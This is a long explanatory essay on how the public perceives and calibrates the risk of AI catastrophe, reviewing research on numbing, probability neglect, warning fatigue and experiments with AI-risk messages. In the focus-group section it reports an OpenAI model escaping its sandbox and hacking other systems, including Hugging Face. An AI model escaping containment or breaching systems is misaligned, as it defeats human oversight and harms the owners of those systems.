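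Researchers can also check whether readers' answers depend on things that aren't evidence. If half the readers saw the concerned group's estimate last and the other half saw the sceptics' estimate last, any difference between the two halves' answers would be a mistake, whatever the true probability. Researchers could also test readers on disputes that get resolved, such as rival forecasts of next year's inflation. Readers who always adopt the most alarming forecast should find that bad outcomes happen less often than they expected, unless the alarming forecasters know more.

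Decisions follow a different rule because they depend on the stakes as well as the probability. On a simple calculation of expected losses, a precaution that would remove the danger entirely is worth buying if it costs less than the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. A precaution that costs 0.1% of that loss is worth buying at every estimate in the table, since even the sceptics' 0.12% is higher. One that costs 5% of the loss is worth buying if the probability is 10% but not if it is 1.7%.

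A person who believes the risk is 1.7% might still buy the second precaution, arguing that society can recover the money if the sceptics are right but can't recover from extinction if the concerned experts are. That person is acting as if the risk were above 5% without believing that it is, which is coherent as long as they report 1.7% when asked for the probability.

*The Perils of Prudence* explains why officials should keep estimating a risk separate from deciding how cautious to be. If risk assessors deliberately estimate high to be safe, regulators control some small risks too strictly and tolerate larger ones, and the public may end up less safe than with realistic estimates. For example, if an adviser believes the risk of AI catastrophe is 1.7% but reports 20% out of caution, a minister may add a margin of safety without knowing that the figure already includes one. Using worst-case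 figures also gives priority to the danger experts understand least, because it has the widest range of estimates.

*Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) measured how much Americans would pay to eliminate dangers that scientists understood poorly. On average, people would pay $157 a year to remove traces of prescription drugs from drinking water. In a survey about the weedkiller atrazine, people who thought it put them at risk would pay $229, those who weren't sure would pay $168, and those who thought it didn't would pay $83. The unsure group's amount was slightly more than halfway from the lowest to the highest.

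Viscusi and colleagues consider these sums far too high. They assume society spends $10 million to prevent one death. At that rate, $157 per person would make sense only if the drugs killed about 5,100 Americans a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. This overstates the case somewhat, because the payments were for whole households. With about 2.5 people in each, the implied toll is nearer 2,000, and people may have been paying to avoid illness as well as death. Even so, the sums look like an overreaction, since the World Health Organization found that doses in drinking water are usually below a thousandth of the smallest effective dose. Viscusi and colleagues argue that "better safe than sorry" takes money away from reducing larger dangers that experts understand well.

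That criticism is strongest where people can learn from experience. In their 1991 paper, Viscusi, Magat and Huber gave the example of a gambler choosing between two slot machines, one with known odds and one with unknown odds. The gambler should start with the unknown machine, because it may be better and it is easy to switch if it isn't. LeCun's case for developing AI gradually relies on people being able to switch like this after a failure. If Yampolskiy is right that one failure could be fatal, people might not get the chance to switch, and a government would have good reason to plan for a risk much higher than its best estimate.

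## Does talk of catastrophe numb people or alarm them?

Two readers can accept the same estimate of an AI catastrophe and react in opposite ways, one with indifference and the other with dread. At least four different things can produce these reactions, although people often explain both by saying that the danger is too big to take in. Readers may value each life less as the death toll grows. They may shut down emotionally because they find the prospect unbearable. They may tire of warnings, or stop trusting the people who give them. Or they may focus on how terrible the outcome is and pay little attention to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) blames this last habit for much of the public's overreaction to small risks.

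Most of these responses need not change the probability a person would give, so a survey that asks only for that probability could miss them.

| Response | What changes | What happens to the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to numbers | How much worse each extra death seems | Nothing |
| Emotional withdrawal | How much a person feels about the danger | Nothing, unless they deny the danger to escape the feeling |
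| Warning fatigue | Attention to new warnings and trust in those who give them | It may fall, sometimes with good reason |
| Probability neglect | How much the odds affect worry and decisions | Nothing |

### The same lives in two refugee camps

Insensitivity to numbers resembles the way people perceive light. In some experiments, a lamp four times as strong looks only twice as bright. Psychologists describe this with a power function,

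$$\psi = k\varphi^{\beta}$$

where $\varphi$ is the true size of something, $\psi$ is how big it seems, $k$ is a constant and $\beta$ is usually below 1. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call the same pattern in judgments about deaths "psychophysical numbing". They cite research in which people judged the death tolls of wars with an exponent of 0.32, so a war that killed nine times as many people seemed only about twice as large. (They write "three times", but that would need an exponent of 0.5.) If the curve held for far larger disasters, which is a big assumption, human extinction would seem about twice as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity. When people saw the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost exact proportion.

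Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested whether the size of a threatened population affects the value people place on saving lives. They asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small developing country who had to choose between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees by supplying clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students first rated each of these against a transport programme and a jobs programme, rather than against each other. On a scale from −6 to 6, they gave the small camp an average of 0.45 and the large one −0.20. When the researchers then asked them directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger one, and most of the rest saw no difference.

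The effect was stronger when 162 students judged whether to send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would meet a further 45% of disease victims' need for clean water in a small camp and a further 2% in a large one. The researchers left out students who thought the plane would save more people in the small camp. The others rated the plane's benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time.

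Some versions of the question described a plane with only a 60% chance of working. This cut the expected number of lives saved by 40%, but lowered the average rating only from 5.67 to 5.33. The students responded much more to the size of the camp, which didn't affect how many people they would save, than to the odds of saving anyone.

In the remaining study, 165 students had to decide how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds set a higher minimum for deadlier diseases. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the students saw three treatments together, with the number of lives each would save, most ranked them by that number.

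Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the two refugee experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment matched the original result both times. The experiment with four programmes gave the opposite of the original result all three times, as participants preferred to save 4,500 people in the larger camp. This may be partly because the plane scenarios gave the benefit as a percentage of each camp's need, which invites people to think in proportions. So numbing occurs in some hypothetical choices, but the wording of the choice can remove or reverse it.

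The preference for small camps may come from experience. According to a British Academy article, most deadly events kill few people, so we learn to tell small death tolls apart but have little practice with large ones. If so, a medium-sized disaster should shock people more in Britain than in a country used to mass deaths. No country has experienced deaths in the hundreds of millions, so people everywhere should find it hard to tell one AI catastrophe from a much larger one.

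### Withdrawal and denial

Emotional withdrawal is closer to what most people mean by numbness. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for the way people's feelings shut down after overwhelming events, and some Hiroshima survivors said they very quickly stopped feeling. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues distinguish this from the process they study, in which people misjudge large numbers, because emotional withdrawal helps survivors and rescue workers cope, while misjudging large numbers has no benefit.

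Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, extends the idea to public life. Slovic argues that most people will go to great lengths to save one person in need but become indifferent when that person is one of many, and that this helps explain why good people ignore mass murder. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, adds that a life loses value when a larger tragedy threatens many others too. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes compassion that levels off as victims multiply from compassion that falls. If compassion levels off, people care as much about a million victims as about a thousand, but if it falls, they care less about the million.

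Failure to stop genocide is weak evidence for numbing because governments have other reasons not to intervene. Soldiers may die, allies may object and the intervention may fail. Citizens can also feel a great deal without knowing what to do. That may be true of the American voters who called extinction by AI likely but left AI off their list of top issues.

People who withdraw from a dire message lower their estimate of the risk if they decide the danger isn't real. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire messages about global warming can have this effect. They argued that such messages threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people can protect this belief by denying the science.

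In one experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science, Feinberg and Willer measured students' scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world, then gave them a news article to read. Half of the students got a version that ended with warnings. In the other, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they asked 45 people online to unscramble sentences before answering questions about climate change. Some of the sentences suggested that justice always prevails and others that it often doesn't, to strengthen or weaken belief in a just world.

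*The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) summarises findings that, among people with a strong belief in a just world, a dire message reduced scepticism if it offered solutions and increased it if it did not. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

Willer and Feinberg both worked on that 2021 paper, which calls their original studies underpowered and proposes repeating them with 6,860 people. The criticism is fair, because with 45 participants in two groups, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about 60% of the time. Small studies that find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it.

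Both also contributed to Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Its five replication studies, with 3,216 people, found limited evidence that three highly cited kinds of climate message persuade people. The team then tested the ten most-cited kinds on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, with little difference between political parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. These results don't rule out a backfire among firm believers in a just world, but they make it seem unlikely that one article would have a large effect in either direction.

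### What a doom message did in 63 countries

The largest test of a frightening climate message is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), a trial of 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. No intervention raised belief in climate change by more than 2.3% or policy support by more than 2.6%.

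The trial also let participants have trees planted in return for some effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports that none of the interventions increased tree planting and about half reduced it. The doom message was among those that reduced it, and it also lowered support for climate policy among people who were already sceptical. Despair may explain part of this, but so many other interventions reduced tree planting that the extra reading or writing may simply have left people less willing to do more work.

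The message neither numbed nor mobilised people in general, but it made them more willing to pass it on, which takes almost no effort. The trial didn't measure how this sharing affects calibration. If frightening posts spread faster than others, people who follow the AI debate on social media will see a larger share of high estimates than experts actually give. They could then think experts are more alarmed than they are, even if no single post changed their own beliefs about the risk.

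Fear may also be less reliable than campaigners hope. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a threatening message about climate change had made people see more risk and feel readier to take part in activism. They used the same materials, design and measures on a similar sample but did not find those overall effects. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, lists the outcome as mixed because one finding about humour and age did hold up. Adding the word "crisis" to a consensus message didn't help in the 27-country test either.

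Telling people what they can do is a common remedy for a frightening message. Feinberg and Willer's comparison of dire messages with and without solutions supports it, but their experiments were small. A result from the 63-country trial may also support it. The intervention that raised policy support most asked people to write a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were now doing about climate change. It may have worked by reminding people that their actions count, or by making them think about the child.

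This remedy is harder to apply to AI. A person worried about the climate can fly less or insulate the house, but no comparable household action makes advanced AI safer. An article could explain which laws parliament is considering, or which safety measures companies have adopted. Saying that individuals can prevent extinction would give readers a false picture of the risk to make them feel better.

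### When a warning doesn't come true

A reader may ignore a new warning out of boredom, or because earlier warnings proved wrong. Only the second reason is relevant to the size of the danger, because a forecaster's past failures are evidence that readers should weigh when judging a new warning.

A deadline that passes without catastrophe is stronger evidence against a confident forecast than against a 10% warning. A reader might think it equally likely that the chance of catastrophe within a decade is 95%, as one researcher warns, or 0.1%, as a sceptic replies. If the decade passes without catastrophe, the reader's confidence in the researcher's figure should fall from 50% to about 5%. Evidence against weaker warnings can also build up over time. If the researcher instead gave a 10% chance for the coming year, ten years in a row, and the sceptic gave 0.1% each time, the reader's confidence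 in the researcher should fall from 50% to about 26% after ten years without catastrophe.

News coverage can hide the difference between a cautious forecast and a confident one. If a researcher puts the risk at 10%, the headline "Researcher warns AI could wipe us out within ten years" leaves out the 90% chance that it doesn't happen, so a decade without catastrophe looks like a failed prediction. Reporting the figure would protect a cautious forecaster from undeserved blame and expose one who had been sure. Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026 included a number and a ten-year limit, so it can be judged more fairly than a vague warning. If no catastrophe has happened by 2036, readers who remember only the alarm may trust Hubinger less than the forecast deserves.

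In the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, confident claims reduced trust in the government once they were contradicted. But participants saw the claims and the contradiction in a single survey, so the result is weak evidence about how a public responds to years of warnings.

People's responses to risk also fade even when no forecast has failed. Sunstein cites research finding that many people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, then gradually drop it as their memories fade. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. A few years without a flood give little reason to think a flood plain has become safe, so this behaviour is hard to defend as learning from evidence.

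National opinion is harder to interpret. Americans came to see nuclear war as much less likely between 1982 and 1991. Years of unfulfilled warnings might have worn people out, but the end of the Cold War also gave them good reason to lower their estimates. Messages about the scientific consensus on climate change likewise have less effect on people who have heard them before. That could be fatigue, but many of these people may already have adjusted their beliefs.

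### Paying the same to avoid 1% and 99%

A person showing probability neglect can estimate a risk accurately and still react out of proportion to that estimate. Sunstein's main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome and to state the most they would pay to avoid it. The bad outcome was losing $20 for some participants and a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" for others. The researchers also varied its probability.

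| Outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

In one experiment, people offered 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid a near-certain electric shock as to avoid an unlikely one. Sunstein infers that once an outcome produces strong feelings, the odds have much less influence on people's decisions.

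Sunstein then tried a more realistic case, asking 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. Half of the students also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful.

With the plain description, the average payment rose from $71 for the smaller risk to $194 for the larger one. With the vivid description, it rose from $133 to $241. As Sunstein had predicted, the percentage increase was smaller with the vivid description, at less than half the size. But the difference could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that vivid language made the students neglect the odds.

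In Sunstein's experiment, people neglected probabilities to some degree whether or not the cancer was described in gruesome detail. Paying $71 to remove a one-in-a-million risk values each cancer prevented at $71 million, and paying $194 to remove a risk ten times as large values it at $19 million. Other research that Sunstein cites found the same insensitivity without any gruesome detail. People who each saw only one risk offered about the same insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. A simpler explanation for much of the neglect is that very small probabilities mean little to most people.

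A replication gives another reason to doubt the role of emotion. Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When each prize had only a 1% chance, 70% chose the kiss, compared with 35% when the prize was certain, which suggested that long odds matter less for exciting prizes. When other psychologists repeated this with 7,218 people, 47% chose the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. The kiss experiment tested hope rather than fear, so the electric shock result may still hold.

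Neglecting probability can lead people to dismiss a risk as well as to fear it. Sunstein argues that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" instead of asking how likely harm is. In one study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying on a trip was 0.00000025, which adds up to 1% over 40,000 trips. Readers told that AI has a 0.12% chance of causing a catastrophe may likewise treat the risk as zero, or as intolerable if they picture the catastrophe. Sunstein also says people value removing a risk entirely far more than reducing it. They might therefore prefer a policy that cut the chance of extinction from 0.1% to zero over one that cut it from 20% to 19.9%, although each would save about eight million lives on average.

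Sunstein distinguishes the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind, from probability neglect, the tendency to disregard how likely an event is. A vivid story about an engineered pandemic might cause either. Asking readers how likely they think such a pandemic is would reveal the first but not the second. To detect neglect, an experimenter would have to give different readers different probabilities, such as 0.1% and 10%, and check whether their worry differed.

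Readers who worried equally about a 0.1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe would not necessarily be making a mistake. Sunstein accepts that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability, and AI catastrophe is closer to that situation than arsenic is. But better estimates will not help a reader who accepts an estimate of 0.1% and reacts exactly as they would to 10%, because that reader is no longer using the estimate.

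### Does hearing the other side calm people down?

A sceptical quotation in an alarming article usually tells readers that the disaster is unlikely. If Sunstein is right, frightened readers ignore this information, and it may even alarm them more by giving them another reason to think about the disaster. He cites studies in which people who discussed a very small risk became more concerned, even though most of what they heard was trustworthy reassurance. He concludes that presenting both reassuring and worrying accounts may not help, citing Viscusi's finding that people lean towards the higher estimate of a risk. Cameron did not find this effect.

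Comparisons with familiar risks seem to help somewhat more. Sunstein describes experiments in which people reacted much more strongly to nuclear waste than to radon, a natural radioactive gas, when both posed the same risk. Outrage over nuclear waste had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk, and nearly as much as a 2,000-fold difference after researchers explained how the risks compared with normal levels. These explanations reduced people's sense of threat most when they came from a trusted, neutral source, so a reporter may be better placed to give them than an AI company.

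Two changes in presentation reduced numbing. Students were less swayed by the size of a disaster when they could compare treatments side by side, and people judged wars more nearly in proportion to the number of dead when they saw deaths per day. An article that quoted two professors with opposing opinions on whether extinction was likely would offer neither kind of help. A reader who can't feel the difference between a million deaths and a billion will still not feel it after reading that one expert thinks a billion deaths are unlikely.

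## What have experiments with messages about AI catastrophe found?

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on messages about AI catastrophe than on messages about climate change or vaccines. Most of the AI experiments find that a warning makes people somewhat more concerned, at least when they are surveyed a few minutes later. Results for messages that present both sides are mixed. No published experiment seems to have checked whether a message made people's estimates of the risk more accurate.

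### One-sided warnings

In the largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group except the control group saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risk from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read different content in the same style.

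The existential-risk headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

These results are hard to interpret because participants rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone newly convinced that AI could destroy humanity might give a higher rating while still thinking that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third experiment, participants thought existential risks were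 less likely than present harms but about equally significant. This is odd if they were comparing the end of humanity with biased algorithms. They may not have felt the difference, or a ten-point scale may have been too narrow to express it.

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna varied the tone of a warning about AI, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used them or if they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

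The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the existential risk 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

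Johanna also asked how likely people thought a catastrophe was within five and ten years, and the answers about existential risk differed between groups in the same way. Few other studies separate the likelihood of a catastrophe from the general level of risk. However, the articles differed in information as well as tone, and someone who learns about promising safety work has a reason to give a lower estimate, whatever they feel. Each tone also had only one article, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out, so some other feature of the texts could explain the differences. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

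Raising perceived risk increased support for some policies more than others. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the small differences between them could have been chance. Leaving out the hopeful half of the story would therefore add little support for such an agency. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did.

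In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a longer warning, a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about severe risks from AI. They gave it to 100 Americans and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. Afterwards, participants took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on the most relevant question, whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI.

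The finding about society is the most reliable of these, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, in the same order for everyone. A fall in confidence could be partly because the second set of questions was harder to answer optimistically. They also compared participants only with their own earlier answers, not with a group that read nothing.

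That study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks", changes readers' views. Among the other 718 participants, this wording made little or no difference. A reporter's choice of facts and arguments probably matters more, at least after a single reading.

A simpler method is to ask people whether a message changed their minds. Wilson, who campaigns for a mass movement on AI safety, reports that 79% of participants in a pilot said they were more concerned after about three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks. This is weak evidence even that concern rose, because people are poor at remembering what they thought a few minutes earlier and can easily guess which answer the organiser hopes for.

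### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments to test the sceptics' claim that talk of doom distracts from present harms. In the first experiment, the existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale, the opposite of what the sceptics predict.

The only result in the sceptics' favour came from the second experiment. Participants who had seen existential-risk headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, and their data support that conclusion.

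However, the experiments tested a narrower claim than the one many critics make. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that people can rate two dangers highly on separate scales without giving up anything, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. It accepts that the result is evidence against the claim that warnings distract individuals, but leaves open whether they change what institutions fund, study and regulate. Testing that would require records of news coverage, grants and legislation over several years.

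### Adding the other side

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a minimal form of equal-time balance in a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to read a sentence on AI's promise, a sentence on its dangers, both in random order, or neither. The sentence on promise mentioned solving the world's problems, and the one on dangers suggested that AI "could spell the end of humanity". The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

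Support for AI averaged 2.59 after the promising sentence, 2.41 after the alarming one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the promising and alarming sentences was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. People who read both sentences supported AI about as much as people who read neither. Many journalists hope balance will have this effect, but each short message had little influence on its own, so there was little to cancel out. Support for AI also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since a person can expect both great benefits and a serious risk of extinction.

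A rough survey by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), comes closer to the question of calibration. Over four rounds, they asked roughly 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the likelihood again. One argument, described more fully in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), is that people will build highly capable AI systems that pursue their own goals, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and so lose control of the future. One of the replies listed beneath it is that AI's goals may well not be bad.

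Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main round of 500 people, which did not include counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the genuine arguments.

Grace and Young suspect that the counterarguments caused the reversal. This is plausible, because a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would seldom happen by chance. But people were not randomly assigned to the rounds, and 40 people spread over many arguments are too few to show which counterarguments mattered. Grace and Young also listed no answers to the counterarguments. A commenter suggested adding them, which would make the text a two-sided message that defends its conclusion and might reverse the effect again.

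We can't tell from the direction of the shift alone whether it was an improvement. Before reading anything, survey participants gave a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%, above the median of 5% or 10% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If the researchers' figures are the best guide available, participants who started above them and lowered their estimates moved in the right direction.

One of the eleven arguments cited expert opinion, giving 5% as an example of the substantial probability that experts assign to extinction. It did worst at raising estimates, which surprised Grace and Young because campaigners constantly cite expert opinion. A commenter suggested that people had moved towards the number they saw. Someone who began at 11% and learned that experts say 5% should probably lower their estimate, so this argument may have been among the most informative.

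Two other findings matter for the design of such studies. Grace and Young included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It gave no reason to expect extinction and was among the least effective at raising estimates of it, yet participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. Researchers therefore learn little about whether a message gives people a reason to change their minds by asking how compelling it is. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1% to 5%" made small answers seem acceptable.

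### An hour with a two-sided conversation

The nearest thing to a test of two-sided discussion was an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation in which he raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may understand human values better. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

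Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

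| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The downward shift among experts comes from only two people, so it is very weak evidence of a trend. The larger pattern is more convincing. Before the event, estimates did not vary reliably with familiarity, but afterwards less familiar people gave higher estimates. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

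Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as further evidence that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make an audience both more convinced and more certain, whether or not the speaker is right. Learning how widely experts disagree might reasonably make newcomers less sure of their own estimates, so a large gain in confidence after an hour is at least as likely to indicate poor calibration as good calibration.

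None of the 15 people with a little familiarity lowered their estimate. They all heard the same arguments, and good arguments would move most of them the same way, so this alone does not show that they were gullible. We can't tell from this event how much the arguments influenced them and how much the speaker did. A second event with a sceptic such as Yann LeCun and an equally well-prepared interviewer would help. If newcomers left that event with much lower estimates, many of them would probably be following the speaker.

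There was no such event, and no control group attended a different talk. The conversation was two-sided in that Kestin raised objections and Soares could reply, but it did not give both views equal time, since nobody was on stage to defend a low estimate. The audience was self-selected, and although the survey was anonymous, some may have felt pressure to report higher figures after listening to a speaker they had come to hear.

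The answer choices were also too coarse to measure many important changes. Participants picked one of seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Someone who moved from one in 30 million to 4% would have given the same answer twice, as would someone who moved from 6% to 19%. But if someone moved from 19% to 21%, the researchers would have recorded a rise of 17.5 points, because the answer would have crossed into the next range and they used the middle of each range.

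### Eight weeks of argument

People with settled views are much harder to persuade. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

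The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

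The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. An hour at Harvard could give a newcomer a first view of the subject, but 80 hours of opposing arguments rarely replaced a participant's worldview. The project had only 22 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common such resistance is.

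### Which messages persuade people to act?

Campaigners usually want to know which message will get people to sign a petition or call their representative. The Seismic Foundation and its partners say they want to mobilise the public on AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

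Participants answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A typical person saw each message about three times. This method keeps people from rating every message highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

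The ranking is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms. It doesn't show that people think extinction is unlikely, since someone who gives it a 10% chance might still find a message about their child more compelling. It also doesn't show that the other messages would lead anyone to act, because nobody in the test had to do anything. Each theme had three messages, so a single weak one could pull down the average, as a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did for the mental health theme. The survey took place almost a year before the resignations and warnings of September 2026, which may have changed how people react.

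More recent focus groups suggest that a real incident can persuade people who are not persuaded by warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most people in both groups had not heard of the incident, and it made catastrophe seem much more plausible to both groups.

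Engagious published no figures, used no control group, and also changed other parts of the script. Still, the reaction makes sense, because a listener who suspects that a chief executive's warning is marketing learns little from it, while an escape from a test environment is evidence about what AI systems can do. The escape should raise an uninformed listener's estimate, but perhaps not by much. If such an incident is one and a half times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, a 2% estimate should rise to about 3%. Engagious did not ask for estimates, so we can't tell how much the horrified listeners changed theirs.

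Another approach is to tell people what scientists agree on. Two preregistered experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the gateway belief model to the use of AI for social benefit. Messages about scientific consensus led people to perceive more agreement among scientists, which was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope and, through those, more support for AI research. As in the climate studies, these indirect effects do not guarantee that the messages raised support overall. A similar message about AI catastrophe could also exaggerate how much experts agree, making people's beliefs about expert opinion less accurate.

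### What the studies measured

Several of the people who ran these tests want the public to be more worried. Soares campaigns against building superintelligence, Trippenbach and colleagues want mass mobilisation, and Wilson wants a social movement. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules. People who already believe that the risk is high have little reason to ask whether a message raised estimates of it too far. Their views don't make their data wrong, and Trippenbach and colleagues reported a result that many of their allies would dislike.

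The academic studies have mostly measured concern too, or general attitudes to AI. When researchers did ask for a probability, they could tell only whether it had gone up or down.

| Source | Participants | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | AI's capability to cause harm; likelihood and impact of harms on rating scales |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Level and likelihood of risk; support for regulation and a pause |
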